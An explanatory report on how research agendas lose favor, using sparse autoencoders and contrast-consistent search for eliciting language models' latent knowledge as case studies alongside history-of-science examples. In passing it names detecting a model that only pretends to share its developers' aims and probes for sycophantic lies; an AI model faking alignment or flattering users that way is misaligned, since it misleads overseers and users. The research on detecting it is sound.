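# How research agendas lose favor: refutation, deprioritization and reframing

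## What a research agenda consists of and how it can lose standing

A research agenda is a continuing line of work that has factual claims, methods and a goal, and that needs people and money to continue. Agendas lose favor for different reasons. An experiment may show that a claim the work depends on is false. Researchers also leave work whose claims nobody has overturned because something else seems more promising, and sometimes they keep the methods but change their minds about what the methods are for. These cases look much alike from outside, since each can bring fewer papers, fewer newcomers and an announcement that a team is moving on.

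A recent case comes from AI alignment research. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into readable pieces. In an early progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". In the same post, they said they suspected that the field had put too much into SAEs, but denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. Other researchers continued, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a paper on how to judge what SAEs find, appeared in October 2026.

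The agenda had clearly lost standing with a team that used to give it the most prominence. Whether it had failed depends on which part of the agenda we consider.

### The parts of an agenda

An agenda has four parts. The first is its claims, which are statements about the world that could be true or false, for instance that a language model's internal activity is a sum of a few meaningful components. The second is its methods, which are what researchers do, such as training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), collecting the texts that activate each component, and comparing the SAE with a competing method.

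The goal is the standard by which researchers judge success, and people who share claims and methods can differ over it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe their field's aim as reverse-engineering neural networks into algorithms that humans can understand. Smith and colleagues also consider the more modest aim of understanding networks imperfectly but well enough to do something useful, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

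Resources are researchers' time, computing power, money and attention. Training a single SAE need not take much computing power. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE. But they trained several designs at several settings on two language models, and the computing power required grows with the size of the model under study. Smith and colleagues call the up-front cost of training "major" and suggest giving up some quality to lower it. For a small team of specialists, the scarcest resource is probably their own time.

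### Three endings

Refutation is evidence or proof that a specific claim of the agenda is false. Deprioritization is moving effort elsewhere because the expected results no longer justify the time and resources, whether or not anyone has refuted a claim. Reframing is replacing or redefining the goal by which researchers judge the agenda's success.

This report does not list a separate way for methods to lose standing, because a method loses standing through one of the agenda's other parts. If it does not do what its users said it did, a claim about it was false. If it works but costs too much, the case for spending on it has weakened. A method can also lose standing while working as well as it always did, because its users now want something else.

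Refutation applies to one claim at a time, so an agenda that rests on several claims can continue after one is refuted. How much the loss matters depends on how much of the work relied on that claim. Deprioritization comes from comparing an agenda with its alternatives, so it can happen even if all the agenda's claims are true. The cause can lie entirely outside the agenda, such as a rival method getting cheaper or a more urgent problem turning up. In a reframing, people judge the results differently, though the results themselves may not change. For example, a tool that gives a rough picture of a model's workings is a disappointment to someone who wanted the model's true concepts, but may be a success for someone who wanted help with debugging.

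A single experiment can lead to the refutation, deprioritization and reframing of the same agenda. Suppose researchers find that a rival method that needs few resources beats their tool on a task they care about. The result refutes the claim that the tool is better at that task. It also lowers the expected benefit of another year of work on the tool, and it may persuade some of them that they should have been aiming at a different kind of task.

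A research agenda's social standing depends on how many people work on it, who pays them and how their colleagues regard the work. An agenda often loses favor after it is refuted, deprioritized or reframed, but it can also lose favor because a laboratory closes, a senior researcher retires or students move to more fashionable topics. In these cases, people need not have learned that a claim was false, decided that the return was too low or chosen a new goal.

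### Older names for the end of a controversy

Philosophers and sociologists of science have long studied a related problem, how scientific controversies end. Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific controversies* (1987) collects several theories of how this happens, and two of its chapters provide vocabulary that is still useful.

In one chapter, Ernan McMullin counts a public disagreement as a controversy only when substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. According to the summary in Vallverdú's *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005), a controversy can end in three ways. It ends in resolution when epistemic factors such as evidence and argument settle it. It ends in closure, a word McMullin uses narrowly, when non-epistemic factors such as politics, ethics or a new law end it. It ends in abandonment when everyone involved lets the matter drop, often because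 the disputants die. Vallverdú's example of abandonment is the quarrel between the anatomists Cajal and Golgi.

Tom Beauchamp, in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), uses "closure" more widely, for any termination of a controversy. He treats it as an outcome and keeps it apart from the process that leads there. Beauchamp objects that the ordinary English word blurs a final resolution with an ending that stops short of resolution or truth, and he distinguishes five senses. In Vallverdú's account they are:

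- sound argument closure, in which a decisive argument settles the question;
- consensus closure, in which the parties agree that some of the results are good enough to stop on, although no argument has been decisive;
- procedural closure, in which a procedure designed beforehand for ending the dispute has run its course;
- natural death closure, in which researchers drift to new problems and leave the old one unresolved;
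- negotiation closure, in which the parties strike a deal that suits their interests, intellectual and social.

Beauchamp stipulates the fifth sense for his own purposes and does not claim to find it in ordinary usage.

Refutation fits these schemes best. It is close to McMullin's "resolution" and Beauchamp's "sound argument closure," except that both terms also cover disputes that end in a claim's favor.

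Deprioritization is closest to abandonment and natural death, but it fits them only loosely. A natural death requires no decision, whereas Smith and colleagues made one and published it with their reasons. Those reasons combined evidence about how well SAEs worked with a judgment about where effort would be worthwhile, so the decision involved both epistemic and non-epistemic factors, which McMullin distinguishes.

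Reframing has no counterpart in either chapter. Vallverdú finds something like it in the work of Wiebe Bijker, a sociologist of technology, who describes closure by redefinition, in which a dispute ends when people conclude that the problem was badly posed and restate it. Vallverdú thinks the idea is useful only for limited and very specialized controversies. It also differs from reframing because researchers who reframe may give up a goal that was well posed but too hard.

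Most of the misfit arises because the unit of analysis is a controversy, which needs two sides, rather than an agenda. An agenda can shrink while nobody argues against it, and it can lose its staff even if its supporters win every argument. Consensus, procedural and negotiation closure therefore match none of the three endings. They describe how parties stop arguing, which may well be how a field comes to agree that a refutation has taken place.

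Vallverdú adds one more category that does apply to agendas. In a "mimetic" closure, one body adopts another's verdict without checking it. After the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, the authorities in Sweden and Finland prepared to follow within about 72 hours, without doing their own tests. Researchers can likewise leave an agenda because a prestigious team did, without any finding, estimate or new goal of their own. Vallverdú's main case, saccharin, shows that standing can change with circumstances. European governments that had banned it allowed its sale again during both world wars, when sugar ran short, and banned it again between the wars.

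### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and rewrites that list layer by layer. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries.

Most entries stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that did much to launch SAE research, describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. When directions outnumber neurons, they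 must overlap and interfere, but the scheme can still work if features are sparse, with only a few present at any one time.

An obvious remedy would be to build models without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues tried this. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy example shows why. One neuron either fires or stays silent, and each of four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favors the lower loss, so the neuron comes to represent two features. This refuted the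 claim that removing superposition would give readable neurons, and the team dropped the approach. They kept the goal of finding readable units, but pursued it by leaving the model as it was and decomposing its activations afterwards.

That is the job of an SAE. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activations x and computes a longer list of numbers z, setting every negative value to zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

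Here W and c are learned weights, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from a dictionary of learned directions d₁, d₂, … , one for each entry of z:

x ≈ x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ

(The sum usually includes a constant term, omitted here.) Each dictionary entry is a latent, which is active on an input when its zⱼ is above zero. The dictionary is much larger than the list it describes; Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 numbers. In general, nobody can recover a long list from a short one, because infinitely many long lists would fit. Recovery becomes possible only if almost all the long list's entries are zero.

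Training enforces this through the loss, the quantity that the SAE learns to make small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The left-hand term measures reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, so a high λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and cap the number of active latents directly.

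This loss doesn't depend on meaning or on what the language model does with its activations afterwards. Researchers hope that directions that make the loss small are also the ones the model uses, but this is an additional assumption. Leask and colleagues discuss an example of how it could fail, in which a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1, the small dictionary's penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" latent, also of length 1, needs strength √2, so the larger dictionary's penalty is about 1.41λ for an equally perfect reconstruction. The loss is therefore lower with the nine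 combinations, even though the model works with six concepts.

After training, a researcher interprets a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active and trying to say what they have in common, or has a language model do so. Some latents are very clear. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model. Anthropic's summary of the work lists latents for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code. One latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it. Other latents are much less clear. Smith and colleagues point out that when one types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, the ones that activate often fit no crisp explanation. Researchers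 also have no set of correct interpretations to check theirs against. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured indicator of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory.

### What researchers have claimed for SAEs

"SAEs work" can mean at least four things. They run here from the most ambitious to the least.

1. SAEs recover canonical features, the one set of basic concepts that a model really uses. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic: there is no rival set, nothing is missing, and no unit breaks down into smaller ones. The hope goes back to the early papers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggested that sparse decomposition might recover "the network's features", and Leask and colleagues trace to Bricken and colleagues the conjecture that a large enough dictionary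 would reach the true ones. Bricken and colleagues were more guarded about what features are. They called themselves agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Because the claim has three conditions, a failure of any one of them is enough to refute it.

2. The latents track real structure in the model. This allows for gaps, overlaps and several equally good dictionaries, and requires only that many latents correspond to something the model computes with. Interventions give the most direct support. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* the company describes turning up the bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, after which the model's answers began to dwell on the bridge. That is good evidence about one latent among millions. For latents in general the claim needs a comparison with chance, since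 a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that look meaningful by luck.

3. SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Here the test is a downstream task, one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability, and the result depends on the baseline, the simpler or cheaper method on the other side of the comparison. A common baseline is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property directly from the activations. There were encouraging early reports. SAEs had helped to remove bias from classifiers, for example, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, observe that each of these studies examined a single example in detail and that the baselines varied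 in rigor.

4. SAEs help people discover things they were not looking for. A linear probe needs someone to name a property in advance and label examples of it. An SAE needs neither, so it can turn up a pattern that nobody had thought to ask about. Smith and colleagues had this happen while they were assembling harmful and harmless prompts for an experiment. Their SAE revealed that the two sets differed in incidental formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and a classifier could have learned to spot that instead of the harm. They add that with more time they could plausibly have found the problem without an SAE. The idea has since acquired a manifesto, a position paper with the title *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*.

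The claims are ranked by ambition, but one does not necessarily imply the next. An SAE could recover a model's true concepts perfectly and still perform worse than a linear probe, because the probe is trained on labels for the property being tested, and that property may be a mixture of many concepts. An SAE with a completely arbitrary dictionary could still help a researcher find a flaw in a dataset. Evidence against one claim therefore has to be reassessed before it counts against another.

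## Refutation: when evidence shows that a claim is false

Karl Popper made refutation the center of his philosophy of science. The logic he set out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (German original 1934) is simple. Let H be a hypothesis and O an observation that it predicts:

- If H is true, then O occurs.
- O does not occur.
- So H is false.

If a hypothesis H predicts an observation O, and O does not occur, then H must be false. Observing O does not prove H, however, because another hypothesis may have predicted it as well. For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which even a million white swans could not prove. Popper concluded that scientists should look for results that would count against their theories. He required an effect that other people could reproduce, since he did not think one stray reading was enough.

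The physicist Pierre Duhem had already described the main difficulty in 1906. A hypothesis rarely predicts anything by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, it does so only together with other hypotheses and background beliefs. If A stands for these auxiliary assumptions, the argument becomes:

- If H and A are both true, then O occurs.
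- O does not occur.
- So H and A are not both true.

When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is false. In the nineteenth century, astronomers saw Uranus stray from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The prediction assumed that they knew of every large body nearby, and that assumption was wrong. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet must be. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for the orbit.

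In machine learning, the auxiliary assumptions are more mundane: the code has no bugs, the labels are correct, the network has trained for long enough, and the baseline has no unfair advantage. When an SAE does badly on a test, its defenders can suspect that any of these assumptions is false. Duhem thought that scientists could not use a rule to decide what was at fault and had to rely on "good sense".

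Imre Lakatos took this further in a 1970 essay, arguing that we should judge a whole research programme over time. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For Newton's followers, the core was the laws of motion and gravitation, and the belt included the list of known planets. Because members can always blame the belt, Lakatos held that no single result defeats a programme at once. Scientists can call an experiment "crucial" only with hindsight, often long after a rival programme has explained the result better.

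A single claim is easier to refute than a whole research programme. A refutation is strong when it meets three conditions. First, the claim must be precise enough to rule out some result, as "SAEs beat linear probes on this list of datasets" does and "SAEs are useful" barely does. Second, researchers must have checked the auxiliary assumptions independently, for instance by trying the instrument on a case where they already know the answer. Third, no repair should both save the claim and make new predictions. Proposing that Neptune existed was such a repair to Newtonian astronomy, because it predicted where observers would find the planet.

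### How much a failed test should change a belief

Researchers can use probability theory to work out how much a failed test counts against H and how much against A. In an example with invented numbers, researchers give their hypothesis H a probability of 0.6 and A, the claim that the test is adequate, a probability of 0.7. They treat H and A as independent. An adequate test fails with probability 0.1 if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. An inadequate test fails with probability 0.8 whether or not H is true.

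The test fails. For each possibility, the researchers multiply its earlier probability by the chance of failure, and then divide by the total, 0.534:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of failure | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, test adequate | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.08 |
| H false, test adequate | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.47 |
| H true, test inadequate | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.27 |
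| H false, test inadequate | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.18 |

The failure lowers the probability of H to 0.08 + 0.27, or about 0.35, and the probability that the test was adequate to about 0.55. If the researchers had checked their test beforehand and started with P(A) = 0.95, the same failure would have lowered the probability of H to about 0.18.

They can also check the test afterwards. If it was sound, the probability of H falls to 0.14. If it was inadequate, the probability returns to 0.6, because an inadequate test was equally likely to fail whether or not H was true. Learning that an instrument was inadequate can therefore undo a refutation decades later.

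The result is different for a hypothesis with a lot of earlier support. Suppose H starts with a probability of 0.95, and the probability that the test is adequate starts at 0.7. After the failure, the probability of H is still about 0.87, while the probability that the test was adequate has dropped to about 0.29. By this standard, the astronomers who trusted Newton and doubted their list of planets were reasoning well.

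### Bacteria in the stomach

In the early 1980s many doctors still believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Pathologists had been describing small curved bacteria in the stomach lining since the 1870s, but, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*, others dismissed them as contaminants. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 stomach samples and found no such bacteria. The review *Helicobacter pylori Infection* says that enthusiasm for research on them then declined.

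Palmer's failure to find the bacteria in more than a thousand samples is evidence that they didn't live in human stomachs only if his method of preparing the samples made them visible. He used hematoxylin and eosin, the routine tissue stain. *Comparison of invasive histological and molecular methods*, a modern study of 290 Sudanese patients, describes the bacteria as light bluish rods under that stain and dark blue rods under another, Giemsa. They are therefore easier to miss with the routine stain, but still visible. Palmer also had little reason to expect them, which probably contributed to his missing them.

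The Sudanese researchers found the bacteria in 103 of their patients, about 36%. If infection was as common among Palmer's patients, roughly 420 of his samples contained the bacteria. The large number of samples did not protect against this error because he used the same stain on all of them.

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in biopsies dating back to 1979, and they tended to occur where the stomach was inflamed. *Managing dangerous liaisons* describes how he and Barry Marshall, then a junior doctor, set out to test whether the bacteria caused disease. In 1982 they grew the organism, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, which earlier observers had been unable to do. In 1984 they proposed that it caused gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but they still met with great skepticism. Marshall tested the idea on himself by swallowing a dose of the bacteria,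 and Santos-Dutra, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Helicobacter pylori*, treat this as the proof. He and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Palmer's observation was never in dispute. He saw no bacteria, and what failed was the assumption that he would have seen them.

### Von Neumann's proof

The premises of a mathematical proof can go wrong in much the same way. Quantum mechanics generally gives only the probabilities of measurement results, even for a system described as fully as the theory allows. Some physicists suspected that further, unknown properties, called "hidden variables", fix each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that most readers took to rule them out.

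The proof relies on the rule that, for any two measurable quantities X and Y, the average of X + Y is the average of X plus the average of Y. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule even when nobody can measure X and Y together. If hidden variables gave every quantity a definite value, the average of each quantity would equal that value, so the value of X + Y would have to equal the value of X plus the value of Y.

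This is impossible for an electron's spin. In suitable units, measuring the spin along either of two perpendicular axes gives +1 or −1. Measuring the sum of these two components, which is a separate quantity, gives +√2 or −√2. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. No definite values satisfy the rule, so there are no hidden variables of this kind.

The gap is in applying the rule to individual cases. Quantum mechanics requires the rule to hold for averages over many particles, but not for the hidden values of one particle, since measuring X + Y takes a different apparatus from measuring X or Y. In a note he later added to his review article *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, Mermin (1993) says that a hidden-variables theory can violate one of von Neumann's assumptions without wrecking the structure of quantum mechanics. David Bohm had published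 a working hidden-variables theory in 1952.

The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out the gap in 1935, but few people noticed. John Bell found it independently in 1966 and later called the proof "not merely false but *foolish*".

Some philosophers of physics think that Bell was unfair to von Neumann. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) argues that Bell misread the claim and that the argument establishes something important. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) says that von Neumann claimed to exclude only hidden variables that fit the mathematical framework quantum mechanics uses for physical quantities. Dieks thinks that Hermann misunderstood the proof too. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) replies that Hermann and Bell read von Neumann correctly and that he had overlooked something.

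The dispute is mostly about what von Neumann meant. Neither side thinks the theorem rules out every hidden-variables theory, so physicists who gave up on the whole idea because of it rejected much more than the proof refutes.

### Contrast-consistent search

One of the clearest refutations in AI alignment research also includes a proof. It concerns a method for finding information that a language model contains but may not output. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat a common misconception even though its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. A linear probe might recover that information, but training one requires labels, which people can't supply for questions too hard for them to answer.

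In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels for training.

1. Take a set of yes–no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
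3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to remove the uninteresting difference that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, the supposed probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

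Training makes the following loss small, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term measures consistency. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9, "No" should have 0.1. With this term alone, the probe could assign 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term rewards confidence. The loss is 0.01 for a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 and 0.5. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

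The results looked promising when Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With one model excluded because it had already trained on most of the datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS stayed above 82%.

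Burns and colleagues also argued that the method should find knowledge in particular, because truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". A probe that satisfies them would therefore probably be reading the model's knowledge. If they were right, the method might work even where no human could check the answers.

Roger raised early doubts about how few such features there are. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (March 2023), he ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds the accuracy had fallen only slightly, so there were at least 20 candidates for the model's latent knowledge. He also found that untrained probes with random weights reached about 75% on some easy datasets. (They can beat 50% because the CCS loss does not determine which end of the scale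 means "true", and researchers choose the more accurate reading.) Burns replied that he had not claimed to find a unique direction. He added that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors, and that the 20 probes might all sort statements in nearly the same way.

### The proof and the experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, attacked the argument directly in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Their first theorem shows that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes–no property of a question. Let h be such a property, for instance whether the question contains an even number of letters, with h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it does not. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe's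 final answer is the average of h and h, which is h, so in this example it answers "yes" exactly when the question contains an even number of letters.

The second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. It shows that for any probe and any set of answers, some probe has the same loss as the original and gives those answers. This new probe replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ wherever the original's answer differs from the desired one. The proof requires a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. The replacement doesn't change this loss because the two probabilities remain exactly as consistent and as confident as before.

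The theorems, like von Neumann's proof, are limited by what their premises cover. They show that such probes exist, but not that they can be expressed as linear probes or that training would find them. A defender of CCS could reply that in real models the linear probe with the lowest loss happens to be the one for truth. That is a claim about how models store information, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it experimentally.

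They took film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. CCS probes were highly accurate on the original reviews, but on the altered ones their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods that don't use consistency did the same: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

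The probe in the theorem responds to a combination of the added word and the answer, for example "Shed" with "positive" or "Banana" with "negative". A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high loss, because both versions of a review end with the same word and would get equal probabilities.

Adding "Banana" to a dataset is unrealistic, so the next experiment used something more natural. The researchers added a sentence to each review giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have been detecting whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end, but that would not be knowledge about the review either. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce this effect.

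In a third experiment, Alice stated no opinion about the text being classified. The prompt showed Alice classifying other texts by topic and always mislabeling companies because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

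Farquhar and colleagues also trained probes with labels, and these worked well in all the experiments, so the added words had not garbled the model's representation of the review. CCS had found something else even though the information was still there.

### What fell and what survived

The refuted claim is that consistency under negation is specific to knowledge, so a probe with a low CCS loss is probably detecting the model's knowledge. It was unusually easy to refute because Burns and colleagues had written it as a formula. The proof refutes it for the loss function, and the experiments refute it for the linear probes that people train in practice.

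Truth is still consistent under negation, but nearly everything else is too. The original accuracy figures also still hold, and Farquhar and colleagues got similarly high scores on unaltered prompts. They accept that pairs of contrasting texts may remain useful for studying models.

The refutation also left open the possibility of finding a model's knowledge without labels, but made it seem less likely. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that later methods will run into the same problem, because a model that predicts human writing needs to represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

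### Work on eliciting knowledge without labels in 2025 and 2026

Later work has explained why CCS behaves as it does. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on each half of the loss separately, using five datasets on which the full method does well. Accuracy was between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone, and between 81% and 100%, close to the full method, with the confidence term alone. The consistency term, which was central to the original argument, was therefore contributing little. They also found that the confidence term favors directions along which the activations vary a lot, which fits the finding that CCS picks up whatever is most prominent. They propose a version that measures consistency relative to this variation, no longer depends on random starting weights, and can show when a dataset contains several features that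 separate the pairs.

Burns meanwhile co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which takes a different approach. It accepts that many prominent features are logically consistent. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has the language model label a whole dataset by itself. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others, and it penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The researchers then train the model on these labels.

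On grade-school math problems, ICM reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on the correct labels and 67.0% for CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, ICM reached 90.9%, training on the correct labels 92.0%, and CCS 63.0%. Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the sun with the quality of a poem.

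Lakatos would have respected this kind of repair, since it led to new predictions and several came true. But the test may have been too easy. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement from correct examples in the prompt could be achieved with simpler methods. Examples with random labels gave 53–93% of it, depending on the dataset. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, after removing contradictions, gave 83–100%.

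They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The rule for which labels counted as consistent used the correct answers, so one easy item could reveal the labels of harder ones. When they ran the published ICM code on another dataset, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%. These problems with auxiliary assumptions make ICM's success less certain, but they don't show that it was an illusion.

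Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then ran harder tests comparing CCS, PCA, several ways of prompting, and probes trained with labels on an easier task. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the question in the prompt was whether they were true.

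The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as on math. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM, but they tested the less compute-intensive method of feeding predictions back, which had produced similarly accurate labels. None of the methods was reliable on all the tests, and combining them only partly helped. Farquhar and colleagues' hypothesis has therefore held up so far for the methods tested this way. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers for comparison.

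Labels have not proved a simple solution either. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements can classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This happens in the model's early layers but not in its middle ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and falsehood studied did well on each, although a probe trained only on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not work on the other kinds.

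CCS remains in use for more modest purposes. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false statements by language models, includes it as one of the detectors. CCS trains its probe without labels, but the benchmark uses labels to decide which end of the probe's scale means "false". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which studies a related method, notes that people have to know which of two statements is correct before they can write a matched true and false pair.

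## Which claims about sparse autoencoders have been tested and failed

The claims about SAEs are vaguer than the one behind CCS, but the strongest of them can be tested in parts. If SAEs recover a model's canonical features, their dictionaries should be complete, atomic and unique, and researchers can test each property separately. The next strongest claim, that latents track real structure in the model, is harder to refute because it requires less of SAEs.

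### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If an SAE's dictionary were complete, a larger SAE would have nothing to add. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching, in which they inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and if it rose, the latent duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. They applied the method to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to two for Gemma 2 2B.

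Trying every combination of latents would have taken too long, so the cosine similarity between their directions served as a shortcut. It is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For GPT-2, adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to reduce the error if the latent's similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3, and that SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 when the phrase occurs, twice the rise in the larger SAE.

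Leask and colleagues continued in this way up to 12,288 latents, and new latents kept improving the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs are incomplete. But probably few people expected 768 latents to capture everything in GPT-2. The hope was that a large enough dictionary would be complete, and stitching can't refute that, because it can only show what an SAE is missing by comparing it with a larger one.

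A large dictionary can also go wrong by merging concepts, as in the "blue square" example. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Many of the 2,304 entries closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

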